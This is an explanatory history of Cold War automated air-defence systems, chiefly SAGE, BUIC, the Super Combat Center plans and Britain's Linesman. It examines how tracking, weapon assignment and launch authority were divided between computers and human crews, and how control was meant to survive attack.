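# Automated defence systems of the Cold War and early 1990s: central control, expert systems and human override

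## What were these systems, and what would "a single controlling system" mean?

Between the 1950s and the early 1990s, the United States and the Soviet Union built or planned computer systems to detect a nuclear attack, direct the defence against it and, in a few designs, fire without waiting for a person. The first large one was the American SAGE, or Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. It was "semi-automatic" because computers turned radar reports into tracks of approaching bombers and did the calculations, while Air Force crews used the results to make specified decisions at set points. Daniel Volmar, in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), counts nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s alone, most of them descended from SAGE. Later decades brought missile-warning networks, missile defences and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an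 American research programme of the 1980s that aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space.

### Why defence turned to computers

Before SAGE, people ran air defence by eye, telephone and plotting board. IBM's manual for the SAGE computers, *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), describes the detection, evaluation and interception of bombers under the old arrangement as "completely dependent on human operation". During a false alarm in 1952, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dew Line*, the first report of enemy planes took 90 minutes to reach the people in charge. A jet flying at 500 miles an hour covers 750 miles in that time. According to an Air Force film about SAGE (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2017), bombers in a mass raid could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks.

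One remedy was to detect bombers further out. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radars across the far north of the continent, with 57 main sites about 50 miles apart. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) report in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that the line's planners wanted at least two hours' warning of supersonic bombers.

Missiles took away most of those two hours. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the US Congress, put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could land in 15 minutes, or less if it was aimed at a coastal target such as Washington. The President would not have had all of that time to think, because warning crews first had to detect and confirm the attack, and afterwards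 somebody had to pass the orders to the forces. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, writing after the Cold War, when ICBM flight times were much the same, subtracted the time American launch procedures take, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together.

A defence had the least time to act if it tried to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn. A missile at that stage is an attractive target because it is hot, easy to find and still carrying all its warheads. *Booster Characteristics*, part of a 1984 background paper from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives burn times of three minutes for a missile like the American MX and five for the Soviet SS-18. It also cites studies for the Defense Department which found that designers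 could cut the burn to under a minute if they accepted a 25 percent smaller payload.

| Threat | What the figure measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic bomber | Warning the DEW Line's planners aimed for | At least 2 hours | Wainstein and colleagues |
| Intercontinental missile | Flight from launch to target | About 30 minutes | Hamre and colleagues |
| Intercontinental missile | Minimum warning from the northern radars of the 1960s | Close to 15 minutes | Wainstein and colleagues |
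| Submarine missile | Flight from launch to target | 15 minutes or less | Hamre and colleagues |
| Missile in boost phase | Time until the engines stop | 3 to 5 minutes; under 1 for a possible fast-burning type | *Booster Characteristics* |

The number of objects to track made the problem harder. Once its engines stop, a single large missile can release ten warheads, each aimed at a different place, along with decoys that look like warheads to a sensor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) used the example of an attack by 1,000 missiles carrying 10,000 warheads. In the middle of the flight, a defence might have to account for a million objects and pick out thousands of warheads from hundreds of thousands of decoys. These were planning figures, and the true count would have depended on Soviet choices, but even a much smaller attack would have overwhelmed people working by hand.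 The Office concluded that humans could not decide fast enough to direct the battle. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had already come to a similar view. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) attributes the spread of military computers to faster, longer-range weapons, and predicts that defence against nuclear missiles will rely almost completely on automation.

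The third pressure was the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. In the United States only the President could order the use of nuclear weapons, and the system for carrying out such an order was small. Hamre and colleagues counted 13 radar sites for detecting missiles, three national command centres and 15 command posts for the commanders of the nuclear forces. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads it could use against them. If the President died, a successor gained the authority only after lawfully assuming the office, and finding that successor might take time.

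Governments tried several ways around this. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. American planners also took up launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. This was meant to get the missiles away before they were destroyed, but it relied on the sensors being right. The National Security Archive (2019) published extracts from a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured launch on warning as a response to submarine-launched missiles aimed at ICBM sites, and records of how the doctrine entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order to the missiles even if the leadership had been killed.

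### Warning, command, battle management and release

Four terms recur in this history, and they name different jobs.

Early warning is the detection of an attack soon enough to respond. By about 1980 the United States relied on satellites that picked up the heat of a missile launch and on large radars that detected the missile later in its flight. The Pentagon required data from two different kinds of sensor to detect and confirm an attack, because a false warning could have terrible results.

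Command and control is the wider arrangement of people, rules, computers and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. In the United States, according to Hamre and colleagues, a warning went first to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Its commander was mainly responsible for judging the report and conferred with Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and the command centre in the Pentagon. If they believed the attack was real, they alerted the President and the Secretary of Defense.

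Battle management is the part of command and control that matches sensors and weapons to targets during a fight. The Office of Technology Assessment lists its tasks as tracking targets, assigning weapons to them, aiming, firing, guiding the weapons in flight and assessing the damage. The speeds and the number of targets make this work for a computer. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, during which its target warhead moves 1,750 kilometres. The interceptor therefore has to head for where the warhead will be, predicted from the warhead's past motion. The same calculation has to be made for every other target, and the list of targets changes with every hit and miss.

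Release authority means both the right to permit a weapon to be fired and the person or post that holds that right. The President held it for American nuclear missiles, but the crews would receive a coded message rather than an order in person, and they were prepared to carry out any message that met the exact specification for codes and format. For defensive weapons, a commander at a much lower level could hold the authority, or give permission in advance for a stated set of circumstances.

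### Three meanings of central control

The idea of a single controlling system has combined several separate jobs from the start. In the early 1950s an Air Force advisory committee under the physicist George Valley recommended, in MITRE's summary, "a centralized computer system for improved tracking and weapons control". The recommendation covers two tasks, tracking aircraft and controlling weapons, and leaves open whether a person has to approve each shot.

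The first question to ask about any of these systems is whether the picture of the battle is formed in one place. In *AN/FSQ-7*, a history of the SAGE computer, Robert Everett, one of SAGE's designers, calls for a complete and up-to-date air defence picture over wide areas of the country. The second question is whether decisions are made in one place, above all which weapon goes to which target. The third is whether the machine may fire without human approval. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves, whereas with human override it will fire unless a person intervenes in time.

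For example, a hypothetical island might have three missile batteries, in the north, east and west, and a headquarters in the middle. Each battery has its own radar, computer and crew.

Suppose that all three radars report to a headquarters computer, which merges their reports into one map and sends a copy to each battery. The island then has a single picture, but each battery commander still chooses targets and presses the button to fire. Because the commanders see the same map and nobody assigns targets, all three may well shoot at the same bomber.

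Suppose the radar links are cut and only a telephone remains. The northern commander reports four aircraft and says he has two missiles left; the eastern commander reports one aircraft and six missiles. An officer at headquarters tells the eastern battery to take on two of the northern battery's targets, and the crews fire when ordered. Headquarters now makes the decisions, but there is no common picture of the aircraft. If the two batteries have counted the same aircraft twice, the officer has no way to find out.

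Finally, suppose the island has no headquarters or telephone, and each battery's computer fires at any fast aircraft that comes within 30 miles, without anyone's approval. Firing is then automatic but not centralised, because the three computers are separate, each with its own limited view of the sky and its own list of targets. The island has human override only if each crew has a switch that halts its battery.

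The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a battle-management system can be arranged by who settles competing claims on weapons or by who passes tracking data to whom, and that people sometimes confused the two. Some designs deliberately combined central and distributed control. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel advising the SDI programme on computing, recommended spreading functions across the system while keeping command authority and the assessment of the overall situation central. On the island, the batteries would then pick their own targets, while headquarters would keep a rough overall view and decide whether anyone may fire.

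Fully centralised control brings both information and decisions to one place, which directs all parts of the system. Under decentralised control, the parts can track targets and act by themselves within limits set from above. Either kind can include a human in the loop, human override, or neither.

### The systems in order of date

- 1953: the US Air Force chooses SAGE over a rival design, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *10 Apr 1953*.
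- 1957: the Air Force takes over the finished DEW Line, which U.S. Space Force's *North America’s Polar Shield* records as running until 1993.
- 1960: the first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System starts work at Thule, Greenland.
- 1963: SAGE is fully operational, by which time, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out, missiles have become the main threat.
- Early 1970s: American early-warning satellites come into operation.
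- Mid-1970s: Safeguard, an American missile defence in North Dakota, has a short working life.
- 1979 and 1980: a test disk and then a faulty 46-cent chip cause false warnings, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* recounts.
- 1980s: the Soviet Union brings Perimeter into service.
- 1980s: the US Navy equips ships with Aegis, an air-defence system with an automatic mode.
- 1983: DARPA publishes its Strategic Computing plan, which includes expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules written down from human specialists.
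- 1983: President Reagan calls for a defence against ballistic missiles, and SDI grows out of the call.
- 1991: American crews fire Patriot, an Army air-defence missile, at Iraqi ballistic missiles in the Gulf War.
- Early 1990s: American military planners use DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies.

Most of these systems were ordinary programmed computers, which carried out steps that engineers had worked out beforehand. Only some projects of the 1980s, chiefly DARPA's, were called artificial intelligence at the time, and the agency justified them by pointing to what ordinary programs could not do. DARPA's plan describes a computer-controlled radar used in a recent war and built to follow any aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side had the same radar, and its pilots began approaching in groups of four and splitting in four directions as they came over the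 horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The logical fix was simple, but the forces in the field could not make it. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and have it flown out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash effort.

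## How did SAGE divide air defence between computer and crew?

In January 1953 Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had set up in 1951 to work on air defence, published a memorandum by George Valley and Jay Forrester. Valley was the physicist whose committee had recommended a central computer, and Forrester ran MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory. *The SAGE Air Defense System*, an online history, quotes their preface, which lists the system's two parts: a net of radars and other data sources, and digital computers. The laboratory called the design the Transition System because it hoped to build a more advanced one later, and renamed it SAGE in 1954.

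In his memoir *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986), Jacobs, one of the project's managers, describes operators in the old control centres standing on scaffolding behind the plotting board and marking aircraft on it in grease pencil. Valley's committee called this manual system "lame, purblind and idiot-like". *Sage*, a 1957 paper by three SAGE designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, blamed the handling of data. Radars, fighters and missiles had improved, but the methods of combining reports and directing traffic had changed little since the Second World War.

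Forrester already had a suitable machine. In The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a panel with two SAGE veterans, the historian Paul Edwards traces it to a Navy flight simulator. Forrester first tried an electromechanical computer, which was too slow to keep up with a pilot's movements of the controls, and then turned to a digital one, Whirlwind. Other digital computers of the time did long scientific calculations that had no pressing deadline, but Whirlwind had to produce each answer in time to be used. Its designers made it work on all 16 binary digits of a number at once. Sixteen digits gave too little precision for science but enough for control. In air defence, a faster machine could follow more aircraft in the same few seconds. In April 1951 Whirlwind and a single radar carried out the first live demonstration of an automatic interception.

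McMullen's official history, *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, describes a rival design from the University of Michigan that built on British equipment and left control of the battle to about 25 direction centres. Lincoln's plan put control in fewer than ten places. Air Defense Command, whose crews would use the system, preferred Michigan's design because it wanted something working by 1955. In May 1953 the general in charge of Air Force research told the command, without giving reasons, that the service had chosen Lincoln's.

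### One bomber, from radar to interception

A bomber approaching New England from the sea in about 1960 would have entered the Boston sector, which ran from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out over the Atlantic. The sector's direction centre was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York State.

A long-range radar swept its beam across the bomber and received a string of echoes. Ordinary telephone lines could not carry the full radar picture, so a machine at the radar site, the AN/FST-2, reduced the echoes to a short message. According to Thelen in *IBM SAGE*, a collection of technical notes and veterans' recollections, the machine sorted the echoes by distance and noted the directions in which the aircraft first appeared in the beam and then dropped out. It then sent the midpoint of those directions and the distance.

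The message travelled over a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second. Equipment at the direction centre wrote it into the first free slot on a spinning magnetic drum, along with its timing. The main computer, the AN/FSQ-7, might not read the message for several seconds, and a bomber at 500 miles an hour flies well over a mile in ten seconds.

The AN/FSQ-7 collected the waiting messages and converted the distances and directions measured from each radar into positions on a single map. It used successive positions to calculate the aircraft's velocity and build up a track. The designers had suited the computer to this work by having it process the east-west and north-south parts of a position together, which nearly doubled its speed on such calculations.

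The search radar did not give the bomber's height, so the computer turned a second radar towards it. An operator at that radar placed a cursor over the echo and pressed a button to send the height to the computer.

At the direction centre, the track appeared on the 19-inch screens of the operators who needed it. The display equipment redrew each screen every two and a half seconds. According to the Computer History Museum, an operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number, and could call up more information about it. Operators entered other commands with buttons. A smaller screen could show why the computer had rejected the operator's last command.

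Tracking operators passed any unidentified track to the identification room. The staff there had the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft, and if the track matched none of them, they declared it hostile. An alarm then sounded in the weapons room. Two senior officers assessed the threat and assigned the track to a weapons director, who decided to send fighters and gave control of the interception to an intercept director.

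The computer calculated a course for the fighter to meet the bomber. At first the crew passed the heading, speed and altitude to the pilot by voice radio, but later a data link sent them directly to a small cockpit display. Early versions of the guidance program ignored the space a fighter needs to turn, so engineers wrote a better one. The pilot flew the aircraft and the intercept director supervised from the ground. After the attack the computer guided the fighter home.

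### Which decisions stayed with people

| Task | Computer's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Combined radar reports and calculated position and velocity | Watched the tracks and passed on the unidentified ones |
| Height | Pointed the height-finding radar | Marked the echo |
| Identification | Stored and displayed flight plans | Declared the aircraft friendly or hostile |
| Choice of weapon | Displayed the state of the weapons and predicted meeting points | Chose the weapon and committed it |
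| Launch | Sent the commands | One director designated the target and another ordered the launch |
| Guidance | Calculated the course and transmitted it | Supervised the interception; in a fighter, the pilot flew and attacked |
| Sharing fighters between sectors | Kept count of the forces available | Allocated the fighters |
| Change to the standby computer | Copied the current data across | Started the change |

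Everett and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping people in the system. People could recognise certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than "any of our present computers", wording that allowed for later machines to do better. The more important reason was the need for tactical judgment, for example in identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

SAGE had a human in the loop for every launch. An audience member at the 1998 panel asked whether it could fire by itself. Les Earnest, who had worked on weapons control at Lincoln, answered that a launch always took two levels of control, with a weapons director designating the target and an intercept director launching the weapon. Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

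Ron Sauro, a veteran quoted by Thelen, said that "semi-automatic" referred only to the human input needed to collect the data, chiefly the height reading, and not to decisions. His account fits the radar sites, where his example comes from, but the designers' paper puts much more weight on the judgments that crews made at the direction centre.

In peacetime the crews had few such judgments to make. Operators wrote remarks such as "Don't you feel useless" in pencil behind the covers of unused buttons on consoles now held by the Computer History Museum.

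### Bomarc and the line to the launcher

The Air Force's Bomarc missile had no pilot to correct a bad course. It took off vertically on a rocket and cruised at high altitude on a ramjet. SAGE had to steer it close enough for its own radar to find the bomber, and the missile was then supposed to dive on the target. *Bomarc Meeting with AFCRC, WADC and Boeing* (1953) records "substantial question" in June 1953 about whether the planned system would give adequate control if the chance of interception fell quickly as tracking errors grew. Boeing and MIT agreed to find out what accuracy the missile needed. The Air Force later deployed Bomarc, and Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense, 1944-1964* counts eight squadrons of the improved Bomarc B at the end of 1964.

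Earnest led the team that certified Bomarc to carry a nuclear warhead. The team had to show that an accidental launch was extremely unlikely and that no one person could launch a missile. Before this, one of Earnest's colleagues had found a fault in the launch site's test equipment. Crews could switch a site to "test" and send mock firing commands to check the electronics. If they then switched back to "operate" without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise and fire. Boeing quickly fixed the fault.

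The certification team found another fault in the telephone lines. Each launch site had a main line from the computer and a spare, and a box at the site switched to the spare if the main line failed. If the spare was dead too, the box amplified the noise on it into a random stream of digits. The team calculated that this stream would contain a firing command after a little over two minutes on average. A launch also required a direction, a speed and an altitude within a set time, and noise was very unlikely to produce all of these. Most likely, the missile would rise to its firing position and then shut down. Earnest told the Computer Museum History Center audience that this happened in the suburbs of Washington two weeks after the team released its report. The remedy was to make the box shut down when it detected that the second line was bad.

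Both faults bypassed the two officers at the direction centre. The officers' approval controlled which commands the computer sent, but the missile responded to whatever reached it, so safety depended as much on the switch and the telephone box as on the officers.

### Sectors, paired computers and cost

Each direction centre ran one sector, and neighbouring centres automatically passed tracks to each other as aircraft crossed the boundary. Several sectors formed an air division, whose commander worked from a combat centre. Jacobs describes the combat centre as mainly a large display that drew its information from the direction centres. The commander used it to monitor the battle and to allocate fighters among the sectors. NORAD was above the divisions. By the start of 1959 the New York, Boston and Syracuse sectors were working under a combat centre at Syracuse, the first such group to operate.

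SAGE centralised control within each sector, where one computer maintained the air picture and one crew assigned the weapons. No single machine directed the defence of the whole continent. The Army objected to even this much central control over its Nike anti-aircraft missiles. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense ruled that SAGE would direct all air-defence weapons but would send its commands to the Army's batteries through the Army's own control system, Missile Master.

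A direction centre occupied a four-storey concrete building, with the computers on the second floor and most of the crew on the fourth. The AN/FSQ-7 had nearly 60,000 vacuum tubes and carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. Its fast memory held only 8,192 words, while the air-defence program had 75,000 instructions. The computer therefore kept the program on drums and loaded one piece at a time, running every routine at least once a minute and many of them every few seconds. McMullen reports that the small memory limited the early machines to about 100 tracks instead of the specified 400. The Air Force ordered a memory eight times as large and planned to install it in existing machines.

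Everett and colleagues wrote that if the computing stopped, "the sector is without air defense". To prevent this, the 1953 memorandum had proposed three computers at separate sites in each sector, any of which could run the whole battle. Air Defense Command thought the staff and telephone lines would cost too much, and asked for all three in one building. Lincoln replied that the switching equipment would delay the programme by at least a year. They settled on two identical computers in one building, which raised the price per centre from $6.3 million to $11.8 million and meant that one bomb could destroy both machines.

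One computer ran the battle while the other stood by or underwent maintenance. Several times a minute, the active computer wrote changes in the air picture to a drum that both could read, so the standby could take over without rebuilding the picture from nothing. Switching computers took a few seconds, and operators hardly noticed it. Edwards put the computers' total downtime at between one and ten hours a year. James Wong, who had worked on the programs, recalled the system as 98 percent reliable. That would allow about 175 hours of downtime a year, so the two were probably not measuring the same thing.

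Air Defense Command wanted 46 direction centres in January 1954, but a year later it wanted 32, with eight combat centres. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* gives the final number as 24 direction centres and three combat centres, and says the whole project cost more than the Manhattan Project. IBM also counts 27 centres, with 56 computers at $30 million each, and cites a common estimate of $8 billion for the whole project. On IBM's figures, the computers made up about a fifth of the total. Edwards put the total between $4 billion and $12 billion.

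Running the system was expensive too. More than 100 officers and airmen worked in each direction centre. IBM had over 7,000 people on the project by 1958, and Edwards put the peak number of programmers at 800, perhaps a fifth of the world's total. In 1956 members of Congress were shocked to learn that the annual telephone bill might exceed $200 million, though a bulk rate brought the estimate down to $148 million.

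### What the tests showed

The early trials involved few aircraft. MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953) records that Whirlwind managed two interceptions at once that spring, but a larger trial failed because several types of equipment had problems. By the end of the year, the test network on Cape Cod was tracking 48 aircraft. Bell Telephone Laboratories then reviewed the design and made three main criticisms. Lincoln Laboratory's staff accepted two of them in *Comments on BTL Report #3 to ARDC* (1954), agreeing that the arrangements for observing aircraft had deficiencies and that Cape Cod needed to produce more results.

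The main purpose of these trials, according to *Test Program for 1954 Cape Cod System* (1955), was to find weaknesses for the developers to correct. The paper leaves measuring how well SAGE would defend the country to later studies, which should not hold up the work. Jacobs concedes that this later evaluation was also hard, because contrived scenarios could not yield an agreed measure of the system's value. The testers instead compared each site's performance with that of the experimental sector in New England.

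Operational use exposed faults that the trials had missed. Soon after the first sector opened in 1958, its crews began to see two or more tracks for every aircraft. Engineers found that the survey data gave the wrong position for a radar, but correcting it did not help. The cause was a mistake in how the program corrected for a second antenna on each radar. This antenna picked up signals from beacons on friendly aircraft and pointed in a slightly different direction from the main one. The program was supposed to subtract the difference, but somebody had entered a plus sign instead of a minus, which doubled the error.

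Jamming was a much more serious problem. An enemy aircraft could broadcast noise on the radar's frequency and hide its own echo. The noise appeared on the screen as a solid line running outwards from the radar, which showed the jammer's direction but not its distance. In Thelen's example, if the machine at the radar site divided the distance into 100 steps, it could report 100 aircraft along the line, all from one jammer. That is as many as the early computers could track. Several jammers could fill the telephone line with false reports.

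Jacobs describes many countermeasures. Circuits in the radar receivers limited false reports. Other circuits distinguished fast aircraft from slow-drifting chaff, the metal strips that bombers drop to create false echoes. Two or three radars covered the same airspace, so that one might detect the bomber from the side, where its jamming was weaker.

Two radars could also locate a jammer by finding where their lines of bearing crossed, but this worked badly against a group. With ten jammers, each radar has ten lines, and these can cross in 100 places, 90 of which contain no jammer. Lincoln developed a powerful method for removing these "ghosts", but SAGE never received it because of the cost. The Air Force also never finished a programme to spread its radars across many frequencies.

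In the first jamming trials, B-47 bombers acted as the enemy, and their jamming seemed mild. The engineers eventually realised that the aircraft's antenna was sending most of its power at the ground. When they fitted a better antenna, the radars showed strong jamming.

General Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, warned in 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jamming and broken communications. He had a stake in saying so, because he was trying to keep control of his own missiles. Earnest, who had helped build SAGE, had less reason to criticise it. In his first week at Lincoln, he asked a radar specialist what the crews did when an enemy jammed them, and the specialist said they shut down. Earnest later said that SAGE "worked fine in peacetime" but that jamming would have disabled it instantly. Edwards agreed that it would probably have failed in a war, and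 said that its builders had fudged many of the tests.

SAGE's defenders also had reasonable arguments. Wong pointed to the computers' achievements and described some of their capabilities as still state of the art 40 years later. That answers doubts about the computing, but not about the radars that supplied its data. General Partridge, who headed the joint command for continental air defence, argued in 1956 that even a degraded SAGE would be a vast improvement on the manual system. Jacobs confirms that the manual system was extremely vulnerable to every form of jamming.

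Some evidence comes from the Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1963, in which American bombers tested the continent's defences while SAGE was still being installed across the country. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* recounts that civil flights stopped for 12 hours for the October 1961 exercise. Crews therefore did not have to pick out the bombers from ordinary traffic, as they would have in a surprise attack. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, found that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the bombers' tactics. Strategic Air Command gave up high-altitude formations, sent its aircraft in singly at low level and changed its use of jamming. The defence had evidently been good enough to make the old tactics dangerous, but the changes improved the bombers' chances of survival, and Soviet crews could have made the same changes.

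Whether SAGE would have failed also depends on what people expected of it. General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that a defence that stopped a quarter of the attackers would be highly capable. Scientists who met at Lincoln in 1952 had hoped to stop 60 to 70 percent. Edwards pointed out that even half a dozen bombers getting through with nuclear weapons would be a catastrophe.

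## What did air-defence designers learn about control from one centre?

The paired computers in each SAGE direction centre protected a sector against a breakdown, but one bomb could destroy both. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American planners expected it to have intercontinental missiles as well as bombers, and SAGE could neither detect a missile nor direct a weapon against one. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, an official history for Air Defense Command, calls the SAGE buildings conspicuous and concludes that a "mere handful" of missiles could cripple the defence against bombers. Planners at the time called the buildings "soft", although a short guide from the Federation of American Scientists, *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*, describes them as blast-resistant. The planners spent the next seven years looking for a way to keep control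 of the battle after losing the buildings.

### The plan to go underground

In the spring of 1958 IBM announced a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. It was expected to be seven times as fast as the AN/FSQ-7 and take up much less space, which made it practical to put a control centre underground. Air Defense Command was cautious at first. Its vice commander, General Lynn, preferred to give each small group of radar stations its own computer, so the stations could run the local battle if SAGE failed.

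By November, however, a study group that included the command had drawn up a plan for ten underground Super Combat Centers, nine in the United States and one in Canada. Each would control an area about 1,000 miles square, containing two to four sectors, and could take over from any or all of the direction centres there. The buildings had to withstand a blast pressure of at least 100 pounds per square inch, and a revised plan of June 1959 raised this to 200.

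The revised plan also set out how control would pass as parts of the system were lost:

| Option | What still worked | Who ran the air battle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Super Combat Center and its direction centres | Both, as normal |
| 2 | The Super Combat Center only | The Super Combat Center, for all its sectors |
| 3 | The direction centres only | The direction centres, with much more limited control |
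| 4 | A neighbouring direction centre | The neighbour, which ran the lost sector as well as its own |
| 5 | No part of SAGE | A local control centre, over a small area |
| 6 | The fighter squadrons only | Each squadron by itself |

If a missile had destroyed the Boston sector's direction centre while a bomber was approaching New England, the Super Combat Center responsible for the Boston, New York and Syracuse sectors would have taken over the interception. If that centre had been destroyed too, the New York or Syracuse direction centre could have extended its control to Boston. With all of these gone, a local control centre would have directed whatever fighters it could reach, and after that the squadrons would have had to find the bombers themselves. Once the Super Combat Center was lost, authority would have moved down at each stage because the people above could no longer exercise it,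 and those who took over would have seen less of the battle.

The Super Combat Centers never got past planning. The 1958 plan priced the protected system at $2.467 billion up to mid-1964, $272 million more than the unprotected one. On the day the revised plan appeared, the Defense Department issued its own plan, which cut the number of centres from ten to seven. Early in 1960 a department study recommended building none of them because of the cost. Air Defense Command and NORAD replied that the unprotected system would cost more, which is hard to reconcile with the 1958 estimate. They also admitted that the underground version would be ready more than a year later. On 30 March 1960 the Air Force told NORAD that it was cancelling all the Super Combat Centers, citing a shortage of money and more urgent military needs.

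### Backup centres at radar stations

Over the next two years, planners drew up a long series of plans for running the battle without SAGE. In May 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office recommended keeping SAGE only as a "pre-battle system", which would direct the defence until the first missiles landed, when something else would take over.

The planners agreed to put the replacement at radar stations, which already had radars and crews, but disagreed about how many stations it needed and where. NORAD asked for 70 stations with small computers, arranged by SAGE sector. Air Defense Command wanted 29, arranged around American nuclear missile bases. In October 1961 the two commands agreed on 34 in the United States, arranged by sector. The Canadian air force suggested one per sector, 22 in all, to save running costs, although it recognised that this would make each station a more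 attractive target. The final plan also had 34 stations, but four of them were in Canada.

This became the Backup Interceptor Control system, or BUIC. The Defense Department approved it in March 1962, three months after the last SAGE direction centre had opened. Air Defense Command chose sites at least 15 miles from any expected target, with good radar coverage and fighter bases nearby. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division still doubted that five of the sites it first chose would survive.

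The first version, BUIC I, had no new computers. Crews at selected radar stations would go back to directing fighters by hand, much as they had before SAGE. In the Boston area, the station at Saratoga Springs, New York, would have taken charge. North Truro on Cape Cod would have guided fighters under its direction, and St. Albans in Vermont would have supplied radar reports. This network was in initial operation by December 1962, but only in the United States. Canada had agreed to BUIC in principle but had not approved the details, and Air Defense Command's liaison unit in Ottawa warned that the plan "essentially stops at the border". The backup therefore lacked the Canadian radars, although bombers flying over the Arctic would have crossed Canada first.

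The Bomarc missile was the weapon that depended most on central control, so it was also the hardest to use after going back to manual control. A controller could talk a fighter pilot towards a bomber by radio, but the missile had no pilot. In 1960 NORAD was still looking for a way to guide it from the local centres.

BUIC II was meant to solve this with a small transistor computer from the Burroughs Corporation, which could send instructions directly to fighters and Bomarcs. The Air Force limited each centre to five radars to keep the equipment small and cheap. Each centre would follow at least 40 tracks and control at least ten interceptions at once, while even the early SAGE computers could follow more than twice as many tracks. Neighbouring BUIC centres could pass tracks to each other, but operators would have to enter information from SAGE by hand.

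In October 1963 General Gerhart, who headed the American continental air defence command, pointed out that the ten BUIC II centres then due by mid-1965 could control only about 100 interceptions between them, using less than a tenth of the available weapons. An enemy would have had to destroy more places to stop the defence altogether, but the defence that survived would have been much weaker. Gerhart was arguing against further closures of SAGE centres, so he had reason to stress BUIC's limits, but his total of 100 follows from the ten interceptions specified for each centre.

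The closures undermined another part of the fallback, because a direction centre could take over a neighbour's sector only if the two were close enough. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a cheaper ground network, and in December 1962 President Kennedy agreed to close six direction centres. Gerhart warned that closing four more would almost completely end SAGE's ability to cover for lost centres.

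The Air Force also funded BUIC partly by buying fewer radars. To free about $100 million, it cut its remaining orders from 17 to 12 for search radars that could operate on different frequencies, and from 50 to 24 for height-finding radars. This gave up some protection against jamming to help pay for protection against missiles.

In 1964 Air Defense Command proposed to abandon the large centres and replace SAGE entirely with 39 sets of improved BUIC equipment. The Defense Department refused. It decided that 12 SAGE direction centres, backed by 14 BUIC II sites and later by 19 sites with better equipment, would be roughly as effective at considerably lower cost. The first BUIC II site, North Truro, was by then nearly a year behind schedule.

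An enemy with enough accurate missiles could hit every fixed site, whatever its size. In 1962 MITRE proposed putting the BUIC II equipment in vans and moving it at random among three locations about 25 miles apart. McNamara praised the idea as imaginative but did not fund it. Air Defense Command also asked for a control centre in an aircraft, which became the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS). Experts disagreed about whether its radar could pick out aircraft against the strong echoes from the ground. At the end of 1963 the Air Force put AWACS off until after 1970, and by mid-1965 Air Defense Command hoped to have a fleet by 1972.

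### Britain's single centre at West Drayton

Britain, by contrast, moved from several centres to one. In the late 1950s controllers at a group of Master Radar Stations directed fighters from their own screens. In 1961 the Treasury released money for Linesman, which was supposed to bring the data from all the main radars to a single computer centre. That centre would then control interceptions across the country. Linesman's civilian partner, Mediator, would handle air traffic control.

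The case for one centre rested on the government's 1957 defence review, which assumed that a Soviet bomber attack would come with ballistic missiles and that fighters could not save the country from hydrogen bombs. Fighters could still protect the warning of an attack. A single Soviet aircraft with a powerful jammer might blind the missile-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which would oblige the Royal Air Force (RAF) to send up its nuclear bombers as a precaution. Repeated jamming could wear out the bombers and their crews, so fighters had to find the aircraft and drive it away. Because they would do this before any war began, their control centre did not need to survive a nuclear attack.

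Sharing with the civilian system saved money and helped military controllers identify aircraft. Like the staff at a SAGE centre, they needed civilian flight plans.

The planners first intended to put the centre underground at Bawburgh in Norfolk. To cut costs, they moved it to West Drayton, close to Heathrow Airport and the civilian controllers, in a building above ground with a great deal of glass. They also planned a second centre at Prestwick in Scotland but never built it. Many in the RAF protested against the move to West Drayton. The building was vulnerable to attack, and the move made communication with the military radars more difficult. An enemy might also jam or cut the radar links, which would leave the centre without its picture of the air even if the building was undamaged.

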